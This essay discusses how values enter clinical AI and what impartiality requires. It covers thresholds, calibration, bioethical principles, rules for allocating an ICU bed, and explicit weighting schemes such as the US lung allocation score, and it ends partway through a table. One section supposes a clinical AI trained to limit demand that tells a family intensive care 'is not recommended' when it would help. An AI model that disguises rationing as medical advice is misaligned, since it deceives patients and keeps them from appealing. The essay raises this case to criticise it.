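# Embedding ethical principles in healthcare AI, and what impartiality requires

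## Clinical AI and the places where values enter it

Clinical AI is software that predicts, ranks or recommends in patient care. The term covers both a kidney equation with a handful of inputs and a chatbot with hundreds of billions of parameters, because people have had to decide for each what the software should aim at, which mistakes are tolerable, and which patients will bear them. These are value choices, so two people who agree on every fact about a tool may still make them differently. Much of the dispute concerns impartiality, roughly the demand that nobody's interests count for more or less without a reason that could be justified to everyone affected. People interpret that demand in several incompatible ways.

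### The main kinds of clinical AI

The oldest kind of clinical AI is the risk score, which uses a patient's record to estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or a return to hospital within a month. US health officials call such tools "predictive AI", a term that *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) defines broadly enough to cover traditional statistics as well as machine learning. Image readers pick out likely disease in X-rays and scans. Allocation scores rank patients for scarce resources, such as donor organs or, in a pandemic, ventilators. Language models, which learn from text and answer in text, summarise research for clinicians, help them with decisions and reply to patients' questions.

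Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% used AI. That figure slightly overstates the use of clinical AI, because the most common use, at 73%, was software that drafts a note from a recording of the visit, and such a note is not a prediction or a recommendation. Still, 70% of hospitals used AI to predict risks for inpatients, 59% to identify high-risk outpatients and 55% to help interpret images, and 32% ran a chatbot for patients. The survey's list of uses did not include allocation scores.

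Physicians also use language models on their own initiative. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians early in 2026. More than 80% reported using AI at work, and nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported another survey in which many physicians used AI to make clinical decisions. Nearly half of US adults do not know whether anyone has used AI in their care, according to *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (Mukherjee, 2026).

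### Probabilities and utilities

A more accurate tool is not necessarily a better one, because a medical decision needs both probabilities and utilities, and data on past patients can supply only the probabilities. A probability is the chance that an outcome occurs, and a utility is a number for how good or bad that outcome is for somebody. Decision analysts brought this distinction into medicine decades ago, and *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) applies it to AI.

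Yu and colleagues consider whether to give growth hormone to a 14-year-old boy who is short, but not remarkably so, with no known cause for his height. His doctor may weigh two years of daily injections and some rare adverse effects against a gain that could be nil. The boy may think even a chance of two centimetres is worth it, and the insurer may disagree. A better estimate of the likely gain would not end this disagreement, because the parties differ about what a centimetre is worth. Yu and colleagues gave the case to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to answer as the treating physician, as the insurance company and as the boy's parents. Changing the role changed whose utilities went into the answer, while the medical facts stayed the same.

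### One tool from data to decision

Yu and colleagues argue that values enter at every stage of building and using a model. Suppose, for example, that a hospital wants to offer home nursing visits to some of the patients it discharges. Its developers build a tool that scores each patient on the day of discharge, and patients who score above a cutoff get the offer.

Developers begin with old records, which describe only the people who reached the hospital, in the terms its staff used. Some groups will be scarce in these records. Yu and colleagues note that most of the cohorts behind the standard kidney-function equation consisted of Black and White participants, so nobody knew how well it worked for many other groups. Tan, Modra and Hensman (2025), in *AI ethics for the everyday intensivist*, cite models for reading chest X-rays that did well in development but performed poorly on whichever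 sex had too few images in the training set. More data would help, but gathering it takes money and time, and developers must decide how much error in a small group they will accept before release. A model might be right for 85% of patients overall but for only 70% of those in the group with the most disease. The handbook chapter *Values and Principles* (2026), written for academic medical centres, denies that such a model is high-performing. That seems right to me only as an ethical claim, since a developer who cared solely about the total number of correct predictions could release the model in good conscience.

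The developers next choose a target, the outcome they train the score to predict. The hospital wants to find patients who need nursing support, but its records don't measure need directly. The developers could use a return to hospital within a month, death, or the cost of later care, and each would put different patients at the top of the list. Cost is known to be a poor stand-in for need, because people who have trouble getting care also have smaller bills. Even if the score perfectly predicted who would return, the hospital would still have to decide whether nurses should visit the patients at highest risk or those they could help most, who may be less ill.

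The choice of inputs raises a different worry. Age and diagnosis look harmless, but postcode, missed appointments, race or living alone are more personal, and where they might improve the prediction, the hospital has to decide whether the gain in accuracy justifies using them. The use of race in the kidney equation became a national controversy over this question. Tan and colleagues also raise a privacy concern, because software can infer from patterns in a large dataset what a patient has chosen not to disclose, and patients generally have no way to keep their records out of training.

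### Thresholds and errors

The score now gives every patient a percentage, and someone must set the threshold, the score above which the hospital acts. Suppose 100 patients go home, 20 of whom will be back within a month, and a threshold of 30% flags 15 of the 20 who will return and 8 of the 80 who will not. The score's sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whom it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its false positive rate, the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags, is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

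If the threshold is lowered to 10%, the score flags 18 of the 20 patients who would have come back and 24 of the 80 who would have been fine, 42 people in all. Sensitivity rises to 90% and the false positive rate to 30%. The hospital reaches three more patients in the first group and makes sixteen more offers to patients in the second. The software is the same at both settings. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss someone, how burdensome a needless visit is, and what else the nurses could be doing. If managers fund only 23 places, they have in effect chosen the higher threshold, whether or not anyone discussed it as an ethical matter.

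Overall accuracy is a bad guide here. A score that flagged nobody at all would be right about 80 of the 100 patients.

Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If the score is well calibrated, then of 10 patients given a risk of 20%, about 2 return. This is worth having, but it is not enough: a score that gave all 100 patients a risk of 20% would be perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole and useless for choosing among them. Poor calibration in one group can do real damage. Tan and colleagues describe a common measure of organ failure that overestimated Black patients' risk of dying. Triage tools that used it then placed too many Black patients in a lower priority class for critical care. (Calibration, sensitivity and false positive rates can also conflict with one another when one compares groups.)

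Patients notice thresholds too. *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* describes interviews in which patients discussed a tool that recommended a mental health referral when the predicted risk of postpartum depression exceeded 30%. One participant, who assumed that treatment started at 75 or 80%, asked, "what about those people in the middle?" This is a fair question, and knowing how accurate the model is does not answer it.

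### What the clinician sees and who checks

The hospital could show the discharge nurse a percentage, a red flag, a list of reasons or a ready-made order for home visits. A bare flag is quick to use but hides how close the patient was to the threshold. A ready-made order saves still more time but makes it less likely that anyone will ask what the patient wants. *Values and Principles* cites automation research in which clinicians who work with accurate tools gradually check them less, a sensible adaptation to a tool that is usually right but dangerous when it is wrong. So choosing a display partly means choosing how much of the decision to leave to the clinician and the patient. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School and colleagues would go further and label tools with their priorities, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, which gives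 saving costs, patient autonomy and aggressive treatment as examples.

Someone must also check the result, which requires first deciding what counts as success. Success might mean accurate predictions, fewer returns to hospital, patients who feel better, or a smaller gap between rich and poor districts. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* drew on interviews and found that AI experts tend to put performance metrics first and can overlook other kinds of value, a habit that publishing standards reinforce. How much evidence to demand before use is also a value choice, because both delay and haste can hurt patients. Tan and colleagues describe how several health services adopted a commercial sepsis predictor before it had been robustly tested outside its original setting. It later performed poorly elsewhere, with many false alarms, which may lead to needless antibiotics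 and blood tests. Chang and colleagues found that most US hospitals with predictive AI report testing at least some of their models for bias, though such testing requires deciding which groups to compare.

### The four principles

Medicine already has a common vocabulary for such choices. The ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set it out as four principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979; eighth edition 2019). Beneficence is the duty to act for patients' welfare, and nonmaleficence is the duty not to harm them. Respect for autonomy means respecting patients' capacity to hold their own views and to choose by their own values. Justice concerns the fair distribution of the benefits of care. Using these principles to work through cases is called principlism. In *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics*, Childress and Beauchamp (2021) defend the principles as part of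 a common morality, against critics who hold that medicine has its own ethics or that no common morality exists.

Two features of the framework matter a good deal for software. First, each principle is prima facie binding, which *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* explains as meaning that one must fulfil it unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation. Second, the four principles have no prior ranking, as the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics* states. They can therefore conflict, and no rule settles in advance which gives way. In the nursing example, using postcodes might help the hospital find more patients who need visits, so beneficence favours it. Patients may never have agreed to that use, so autonomy counts against it. If the patients whom the hospital would otherwise miss live mainly in poor districts,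 justice also favours using postcodes.

*Ethics of AI in healthcare* (Gorelik, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 227 papers on the ethics of healthcare AI and concluded that the four principles cover what is new about AI. Each principle came up in between 130 and 148 of the papers. The result is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers started with the four principles as their coding categories and sorted 29 narrower issues under them. This shows that the concerns can be filed under these headings, but it could hardly show that the headings are the best ones. The number of papers that mention a principle also doesn't measure how much weight it should have.

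Tan and colleagues would add a fifth principle, explicability, which is the ability to question and understand how a system arrived at a recommendation. A doctor can follow a formula for a change in blood pressure from inputs to output, whereas a deep learning system combines thousands of data points through many layers, in a way nobody can easily put into words. They argue that without explicability, one cannot assess a system against the other four principles. This is surely too strong, because a trial can establish whether patients do better with an opaque tool, as trials did for drugs whose mechanism was unknown. But a trial gives an average, so a doctor has more need for reasons when judging whether a recommendation suits a particular patient and that patient's priorities. Tan and colleagues concede that the more complex methods may be more accurate, and that patients may prefer an accurate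 recommendation to one they can understand. Gorelik and colleagues treat transparency as part of respect for autonomy, which suggests that the disagreement over a fifth principle is partly about classification.

### Whether principles can decide a case

The more serious objection is that principles without weights cannot settle a decision. The philosophers Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, whom *AI Ethics beyond Principles* quotes, called the four principles "merely names for a collection of sometimes superficially related matters for consideration". On their view, the principles have no systematic relation to one another, so they offer no help when two of them conflict, which is when help is needed. Adding explicability to the list would only add another possible conflict.

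Beauchamp and Childress reply that the weighing, which they call balancing, is a matter of judgement in context. *Compassionate Principlism* recounts their example of a physician who must either stay late with a patient or take her son to the library as she promised. She asks how urgent the library trip is, whether it could wait, and whether a colleague could take the case. If the patient will probably die without her, the patient's claim is weightier. For general policies, they propose specification, which means turning a broad principle into a more definite rule. They accept that some conflict remains, and add that no general moral theory has produced a complete system of norms for health care either.

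Critics have challenged both parts of the reply. *Principlism's Balancing Act* argues that balancing and specifying both require an account of what is good for people, which principlism lacks. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) defends balancing but rejects specification, arguing that it multiplies rules. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024) addresses the broader challenge that no set of rules can fully capture ethics.

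The principlist reply is persuasive for a physician at the bedside, and I think most clinicians would agree, because she can look at the particular case and weigh things differently tomorrow. It is less persuasive for the nursing score. The hospital applies one threshold to everybody who goes home, so the score's designers must do the balancing beforehand, for patients they will never meet. They produce something closer to a specification, and a nurse can correct it only if she has the time and the authority to override the score. If the designers set the threshold at 10%, then among patients right at that mark the hospital makes nine needless offers for each person who would have returned. At 30% it makes a little over two. Someone has to choose between those ratios, and neither follows from beneficence, nonmaleficence, autonomy or justice.

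## What impartiality can require of a clinical system

Most people would say that whoever sets such a threshold should at least be impartial, but philosophers disagree about what that involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) discusses Bernard Gert's definition, on which someone is impartial towards a group in a certain respect if their actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group benefit or suffer. Impartiality is therefore always relative to a particular group and a particular respect. For example, a professor may be impartial between job candidates and also between her own children, although she compares the candidates on merit and would never treat her children that way.

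The definition is purely formal, so a decision can meet it without being moral. A killer who chooses victims for their resemblance to a celebrity, for example, may be impartial with regard to their religion. Moral impartiality also requires a view about which differences between people may affect a decision, and people disagree about this.

### One bed and three patients

In a hypothetical case, an intensive care unit has one free bed and three patients who could use it. One of them, C, is disabled and arrived first. The doctors agree on all the figures.

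| Patient | Age | Survival without the bed | Survival with the bed | Years left if saved | Expected years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 50% | 80% | 40 | 12 |
| B | 70 | 20% | 60% | 10 | 4 |
| C | 50 | 40% | 70% | 15 | 4.5 |

The last column multiplies the gain in survival by the years left, so for A it is 0.30 × 40 = 12.

Suppose the hospital wants a score to rank the three patients. If the aim is to save the most lives, B comes first, because the bed raises B's chance of survival by 40 percentage points and the others' by 30. If the aim is to save the most years of life, A comes first by a wide margin. Treating the sickest first would favor B, treating the youngest first would favor A, and going by waiting time would favor C. A lottery would give each of them a one in three chance. A programmer could write any of these rules without using a patient's name, race or bank balance.

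### Ignoring groups and treating like cases alike

The simplest proposal is that the system should ignore group membership, such as race, sex, religion or disability. This blocks open prejudice, and an auditor can check it by reading the list of inputs. But it doesn't determine how to choose between A, B and C. It only rules out counting C's disability, and even that can cause problems. A disability can change the chance of surviving an illness, so a system that ignored it might give C a wrong prognosis. Deleting an input such as race also doesn't remove its influence, since other inputs carry much of the same information.

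The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a deeper objection using Ronald Dworkin's distinction between equal treatment and treatment as an equal. A court that jailed every accused person for a year, guilty or innocent, would give them equal treatment but would not treat them as equals, because it would ignore what each could rightly claim.

Perhaps the system should treat like cases alike, which another encyclopedia article, also called *Impartiality*, describes as the most common characterisation of impartiality. This requires a standard for deciding which cases are alike, because a racist who sincerely believes that one race's welfare matters less can apply that belief with perfect consistency. Medicine's traditional standard is clinical need. *Physicians’ Professional Role in Clinical Care* (Pozzi and van den Hoven, 2023) draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held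 that each sphere of social life has its own grounds for distributing goods. In medicine the ground is need, while money and status belong to other spheres. It is hard to dispute at least that illness, rather than wealth, gives someone a claim to treatment.

"Need" is ambiguous. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, say that there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation. If need means danger without treatment, B needs the bed most. If it means capacity to benefit, B still comes first when benefit is measured by chances of survival, but A comes first when it is measured in years of life. A standard of need rules out many bad reasons but leaves most of the hospital's problem unsolved.

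### Counting every benefit equally

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought it self-evident that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view... of the Universe", and that a rational being should aim at the good generally. A utilitarian clinical system would give each unit of health the same weight, whoever received it, and maximise the total. If the unit is a year of life, the system would give the bed to A.

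The designers would still have to decide whose benefits to count. William Godwin argued in 1793 that one should rescue an archbishop from a fire before a chambermaid, because his writings would improve thousands of lives. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle considered social worth and dependants when allocating scarce dialysis machines, and critics objected that the policy favoured parents and churchgoers. Persad and colleagues would count a patient's usefulness to others only in some public health emergencies, such as when the patient makes the vaccine.

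Their main objection to maximising is that people, not units of health, deserve equal treatment. Treating appendicitis gives a few people a large benefit, while capping teeth gives many people a small one. The total benefit could be the same, but the two policies treat individuals very differently. John Rawls made a related complaint about utilitarianism in general, that it does not take seriously the distinction between persons because it adds up gains and losses as though one person experienced them all.

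### Disability and life-years

C's case illustrates a more specific objection, that counting life-years discriminates against disabled people. Suppose A recovers and the choice is between B and C. C is slightly ahead in years of life, 4.5 to 4. But many health systems adjust years for their quality, producing quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). Persad and colleagues cite a measure used by the UK's National Health Service in which a year with moderately impaired mobility counted as 0.85 of a year in perfect health. If that is C's disability, and B has no impairment, C's 4.5 years become about 3.8, and C loses the bed to B because of impaired mobility. Yet Persad and colleagues point out that someone who has adapted to a wheelchair might reasonably value another year as much as anybody else does.

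One reply is to drop the quality weights and count only years of life. That helps C against B, but it leaves C's shorter life expectancy in the calculation. If a non-disabled 50-year-old with the same illness could expect 30 more years, the bed would be worth 9 years to that person, twice what it is worth to C. A defender of life-years can say that the score uses only the prognosis and would rank a non-disabled patient with 15 years left the same. This answers the charge of prejudice well, but it is less convincing for people whose disabilities shorten life, because they will lose under the rule repeatedly, and worse care may be part of the reason they die early. Persad and colleagues argue that poor adolescents should rank equally with wealthy ones even if society has invested less in them, since a rule should not accept the results of an unjust status quo. The same reasoning seems to apply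 to any years that poor care has taken from C.

A hospital could instead count only the near future. All three patients would live at least five years if saved, so with a five-year horizon the expected gains are 1.5 years for A, 2 for B and 1.5 for C, which puts C level with A. But this counts A's 40 years as no more than B's 10, which many people will find hard to accept.

### Priority to the worse off

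Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. In medicine the obvious version is to treat the sickest first, which favours B. This reflects a strong feeling that one must not stand by while somebody dies, but Persad and colleagues reject it for persistent scarcity. They object that someone with progressive liver disease may look fairly well today and later be worse off than the acutely ill patient who received the liver. This objection is weaker for intensive care than for organs, because another bed may be free tomorrow. They also object that the sickest patients may gain little from treatment.

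The other version looks at whole lives. A patient who dies at 35 has had half the life of one who dies at 70, so A is the worst off of the three. People planning prudently for themselves would also favour life-saving treatment early in life, to improve their chances of growing old. Persad and colleagues build a "complete lives system" on this idea and combine it with prognosis, the number of lives saved and lotteries. They give the highest priority to people between roughly 15 and 40, ahead of infants, arguing that an adolescent has plans and has received years of care and education that an early death would waste. Critics reply that this discriminates unfairly against children.

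If B calls the system ageist, its defenders can reply that everyone who is 65 was once 25, so a rule that prefers the young treats people differently at different ages without treating any whole life as worth less. This reply works well for a rule that has been in force for a lifetime. But if the hospital adopts the rule this year, B will have lower priority at 70 without ever having had the higher priority at 25.

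The philosophers Samuel Kerstein and Greg Bognar would change the system in other ways. According to *Standing By Our Principles* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2010), they support treating the sickest first and taking quality of life into account. Considering quality of life is risky because it can either raise or lower a patient's priority. If C's disability has made C's life go worse, a prioritarian should move C up the list, but a system that maximises QALYs would move C down for the same reason.

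### Equal chances

A lottery avoids all these comparisons. *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) is its best-known philosophical defence. Taurek argues that the numbers do not matter in themselves. He imagines owning a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who need a fifth each. Most people think he should save the five, because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek imagines David replying, "Worse for whom?" David's death would be worse for David, and nobody stands to lose more than one life. Taurek says he might toss a coin, which would give each of the six an equal chance.

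The intensive care case differs from Taurek's because the bed can save at most one person, whoever gets it. Numbers become relevant once the hospital applies its rule repeatedly. Over 100 such choices, always choosing B would save 40 people who would otherwise have died, while a lottery would save about 33. Always choosing A would gain 1,200 years of life, while the lottery would gain about 683. Somebody who agrees with Taurek can deny that the lottery's shortfalls are losses to anyone in particular, but a hospital would find it hard to say so to the public. *Don't Count on Taurek* adds that ignoring numbers leads to inconsistent choices.

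John Broome, a philosopher and economist, takes a more moderate view, on which fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his remark that people with equal claims have perfect fairness if they all get the same amount, even "none at all". Leaving the bed empty would therefore be perfectly fair, but it would also be monstrous, so fairness cannot be the only thing that matters. A lottery is the next best option because it gives people with equal claims an equal chance. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, holds that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five, but that we should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides the unfairness. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, also thinks that numbers matter, but leaves room for a coin toss when the difference is small.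 Persad and colleagues also keep lotteries for roughly equal candidates, and note that lotteries are quick and hard to corrupt.

Giving patients equal chances of getting a bed can still leave them with unequal chances of survival. The principle behind Taurek's coin, as Bradley formulates it, is to give each person the greatest chance of survival compatible with everyone else having the same. A simple draw for the bed would leave A with a 60% chance of survival, C with 50% and B with 33%, because their chances differed before the draw. To make their chances of survival as equal as possible, the hospital would have to exclude A from the draw and give B about five chances in seven of getting the bed and C two in seven. All three would then have a 49% or 50% chance of survival. A programmer told to "give everyone an equal chance" could in good faith build either lottery.

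Some doctors favor first come, first served because they regard the order of arrival as a natural lottery. This rule gives C the bed, and it spares doctors from taking a patient off a ventilator when somebody with a stronger claim arrives. Persad and colleagues reject it because arrival is not random. People with money, information and a car tend to get there first.

### Terms that everyone could accept

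Every rule so far has respectable opponents, so one might look for impartiality in how people choose the rule. Rawls imagined people choosing their society's principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be, so that nobody could tailor the principles to suit themselves. T. M. Scanlon lets people know who they are but assumes that they want to reach agreement. On his view, an act is wrong if any rules that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Both approaches are attractive because they give the loser a justification addressed to him or her, which a utilitarian total does not provide.

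Rawls meant the veil of ignorance for choosing the basic principles of a society, so using it to allocate a hospital bed is an extension. It also yields different answers depending on what the choosers care about. The economist John Harsanyi supposed that they would assume an equal chance of being anybody, and argued that they would then choose a form of utilitarianism. Someone with an equal chance of being A, B or C would give the bed to B to maximise the chance of surviving, but to A to maximise expected years. Rawls's choosers focus on whoever is worst off, which is B if the worst thing is a 20% chance of survival and A if it is dying at 35. Critics also dispute who takes part. Amartya Sen objects that choosers from one society may never question its local prejudices, and the feminist philosopher Seyla Benhabib objects that the supposedly universal chooser has usually been a white man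 with property.

Real agreements made in advance may work better. The notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) discuss another of Taurek's cases, in which islanders together buy a boat to rescue them if a volcano erupts. None of them knows where they will be when that happens, but each is more likely to be in the larger group, so it is sensible for them to tell the captain to save the larger number. A public hospital is much more like this boat than like a privately owned drug. So one can accept what Taurek says about individuals and still want the hospital to save as many people as it can.

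The argument depends on people moving around the island. People do move through the ages of life, so the argument partly supports giving priority to the young. But a person disabled from birth can see beforehand that a life-years rule will probably count against her, so she has little reason to accept it as a good bet. This is a better form of the complaint about C than the charge of prejudice, and a system that ranks patients by life-years needs a justification that answers it.

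Persad and colleagues ask that any allocation system be understandable to the public, open to revision and hard to corrupt. A published formula can meet these conditions more easily than a doctor's private judgement. They rightly add that a fair procedure does not guarantee a just result.

### Loyalty to the patient at hand

Patients expect their own doctor to be on their side. The philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe argues in *What is Clinical Medicine?*, on the Blog of the APA, that the doctor should be a friend to the patient, although the patient need not be one in return. He cites the physician Timothy Quill and his patient Diane, who had leukaemia and declined treatment that offered a 25% chance of survival. Quill had known her for years and expected her to change her mind, but over several meetings he came to think the decision was right for her, an understanding that equal concern for all leukaemia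 patients would not have given him.

Such loyalty seems partial, but it may follow from a rule that has an impartial justification. For example, a rule that tells all parents to look after their own children first may be good for all children. *Impartiality and friendship* (Baron, 1991) attributes many disputes of this kind to a failure to distinguish the levels at which one might want impartiality.

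Applied to medicine, the argument is that almost everyone will at some time be ill, frightened and unable to judge the options, so everyone has reason to want a doctor who will investigate their case, tell them the truth and speak up for them. If every patient has such a doctor, no patient gains an unfair advantage. But the doctor does not own the bed, and other patients have claims on it, so somebody else should allocate it under a rule that does not depend on who is asking for it. People choosing a hospital's rules without knowing whether they would be patient A, B or C could accept an arrangement in which C's doctor argues for C and the unit decides.

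Taurek's examples fit this division. He allows that a doctor may have a special obligation to regular patients. But he thinks an army doctor with the last of the army's supply must give it to five soldiers rather than to a friend from another country.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. Some patients have a persistent doctor and others have none, so in practice advocacy gives some patients an advantage. Advocates may also cheat. Persad and colleagues report that some transplant centres altered or misrepresented their patients' condition to get them scarce organs. Advocates must therefore not lie for their patients, and the unit must be able to check what they say.

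### When one system advises and rations

Suppose a hospital uses one AI system for both jobs. C's family asks it whether intensive care would help, and it also ranks C for the bed. The bed would raise C's chance of survival from 40% to 70%, so the honest answer is yes. But if the designers have trained the system to keep demand down, it may answer that intensive care "is not recommended", and the family will mistake a decision about scarcity for a medical opinion. They won't appeal, because they won't know there is anything to appeal.

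The Council of Europe's *Emergent challenges in the doctor-patient relationship* holds that the duties a doctor owes to a vulnerable patient do not change when expertise passes to databases and other technologies. If so, the advising part of the system must serve C. The rationing part must not favour C over A and B. The argument for loyalty reconciled these demands by assigning them to different people, but a single system that optimises one objective loses that separation.

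One company could still supply both functions, advising and rationing. The two could share the same survival estimates, provided that the adviser reports them without adjusting for scarcity, says when a refusal is due to a shortage, and explains how to challenge it. A human doctor could fill both roles in the same way, and in a small hospital may have to. The patient needs to know whether the doctor or the software is advising them or rationing care.

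Even if the hospital keeps the functions apart, C's doctor may use the same software, which creates a second difficulty. Pozzi and van den Hoven argue that doctors have a moral reason to follow an advanced system unless they have solid independent grounds for departing from it, and that they often cannot get such grounds when time is short. A doctor who has only the score to go on can hardly argue against it on C's behalf. For loyalty to make a difference, the doctor needs time with the patient and some evidence from outside the system.

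### Impartiality and independence

A system may be impartial between patients and still favor someone else over them. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for any bed that improves survival by less than 50 percentage points, and so turns away A, B and C alike. In Gert's terms, the insurer is impartial with regard to the three patients, but if its purpose is to save itself money, it is not impartial between the patients and itself. Conversely, a charity with no financial interest could build a score that underrates disabled patients.

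The two faults need different remedies. Comparing the system's results across groups of patients may expose bias between them, but it would not reveal the problem with the insurer's rule. That requires knowing who chose the objective and who profits from it, and a label disclosing the system's priorities might help. The Council of Europe makes a related distinction between effects that benefit the patient and those that benefit medical institutions. Cost can be a proper consideration, because money saved on one patient may treat another. But C could be expected to accept only another patient's stronger claim as a reason, not the vendor's sales target.

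### Whether people see algorithms as impartial

A system's impartiality is separate from its reputation for impartiality, which affects whether people will accept its decisions. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) reports three online experiments on the subject, none of them clinical.

In the first study, 118 participants imagined applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager made the decision and one where an AI program did. They rated which procedure would be more impartial on a scale from −10 (the manager) to +10 (the AI), and the average was 4.18. But 76.7% preferred the manager to decide about them, and on average they thought they had a better chance with the manager. One participant complained that the machine would not take his or her charm into account.

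The second experiment asked 369 people whether an AI that ignored demographic characteristics or a human who had preferences about them should make decisions about hiring, lay-offs, university admission and loans. When the human was biased in their favour, 63% chose the human, compared with 19% when the human was biased against them. When they did not know which way the bias would go, and so were in something like the position of Rawls's choosers, 63% chose the impartial AI.

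In the third study, 318 people imagined being a retail manager whom others in the trade either respected or looked down on, and chose whether a human or an AI would interview them for a new job. Of those who imagined being respected, 19.3% chose the AI, compared with 41.4% of those who imagined being looked down on. Claudy and colleagues conclude that preferences for algorithms depend on whether people expect human partiality to hurt them. The difference is large, but most of those who expected to be looked down on still chose the human.

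Nothing was at stake for the participants, so real patients might choose differently. Participants in the second experiment were also told that the AI had no demographic preferences. Patients assessed by a clinical score have no such assurance, and may have good reason to doubt that the score is free of demographic bias.

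## Writing values into explicit rules and weights

The most direct way to build ethics into clinical software is for its designers to write their values down as rules or numbers. Patients who doubt that a score is impartial can then check it more easily. Writing values down also partly answers the complaint that the four principles come without weights, since someone has to supply the weights and can publish them. It doesn't settle where the weights should come from, and even a published weight can mislead.

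### Early ethical advisers

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen described an early attempt, MedEthEx, in 2006. It dealt with one dilemma: a patient refuses a recommended treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The user rated how far each option would satisfy or violate autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence, on a scale from −2 to +2, and the program named the better option. The researchers gave it a few cases that ethicists had already judged, rather than ranking the duties themselves, and the program searched for a rule that fitted all the verdicts. Under the rule it found, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would either harm the patient or forgo a large benefit.

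METHAD, which Meier, Hein, Diepold and Buyx presented in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022), covered a wider range of dilemmas. The user entered facts about the case, such as the patient's wishes and the likely benefits and risks of an intervention. The system fed these facts into a network of linked concepts, each of which raised or lowered others by an adjustable amount. The developers tuned these amounts on clinical cases with known solutions. The system then produced a number between 0 and 1 indicating how strongly it supported the intervention.

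Neither system entered routine care. Both were prototypes that their makers had tried on small sets of cases, with no evidence that patients would do better. They may also be of limited help. Before using MedEthEx, a doctor must rate exactly how autonomous a refusal is, which is already most of the judgment the case requires. METHAD needs plainer facts, but it left out justice, so it could not be used to decide who should get a scarce organ.

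### How the US lung score works

Explicit weights have had far more influence in organ allocation, where someone must choose who receives the organs each time a donor dies. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. According to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, 3,710 people joined the lung waiting list in 2024 and surgeons transplanted 3,340 lungs from deceased donors.

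From 2005 the network used a Lung Allocation Score, which combined a patient's risk of dying without a transplant with the chance of surviving after one. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* cites a study in which waiting-list mortality fell by 31% between 2004 and 2007. But the score ranked patients only within classes that depended on distance, age and blood type. Miller and Alcorn (2021) point out in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* that a very ill patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could rank below a much healthier one at 249.

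In March 2023 the network abolished the classes and gave every patient a Composite Allocation Score of up to 100 points:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₉r₉

Each r is the patient's rating from 0 to 100 on one of nine attributes, and each w is the percentage weight of that attribute. Urgency, for example, has a weight of 25%, so a patient with an urgency rating of 75.608 gets 18.902 points for it. The patient with the highest total gets the first offer.

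Two attributes are forecasts of the patient's survival, one over the next year without a transplant and the other over five years with one. Three concern biological traits that make a donor hard to find: blood type, height, and antibodies that would attack many donors' tissue. Patients under 18 and people who once gave an organ while alive get extra points. The last two attributes, together called "placement efficiency", give more points when the donor and patient are closer together.

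The ratings also contain value judgements. Urgency points rise more and more steeply as death approaches, because someone with four days left loses a quarter of their remaining chances of an offer when a day passes, while someone with 100 days left loses only 1%. Points for survival after transplant rise in a straight line, because a day of life counts the same for everybody when the aim is total benefit. The score therefore combines special concern for the worst off with something close to utilitarian counting. A doctor who thinks a patient's score is too low can ask a review board for more points on any attribute except distance, which leaves some room for judgement about individual cases.

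### From comparisons to weights

Before choosing weights, the network commissioned an estimate of the weights implicit in the old system. Analysts fitted a points formula to past rankings and found that distance made up 81% of it. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, explains that this figure comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over realistic distances, the share would be far smaller, though still the largest, so a weight is hard to interpret without knowing the range of the scale it multiplies.

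The network then surveyed the transplant community in 2020 using the analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from comparisons of two things at a time. The 196 respondents saw pairs of attributes and said which should matter more, and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). The survey had 16 questions, one for each of the 15 possible pairs of the six attributes and one about the two parts of efficiency. The average respondent took eight minutes, or about 30 seconds a question.

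The method treats each answer as a ratio. Suppose someone thinks urgency matters twice as much as survival after transplant and four times as much as distance, and that survival matters three times as much as distance. Reading along each row:

| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Geometric mean | Weight |
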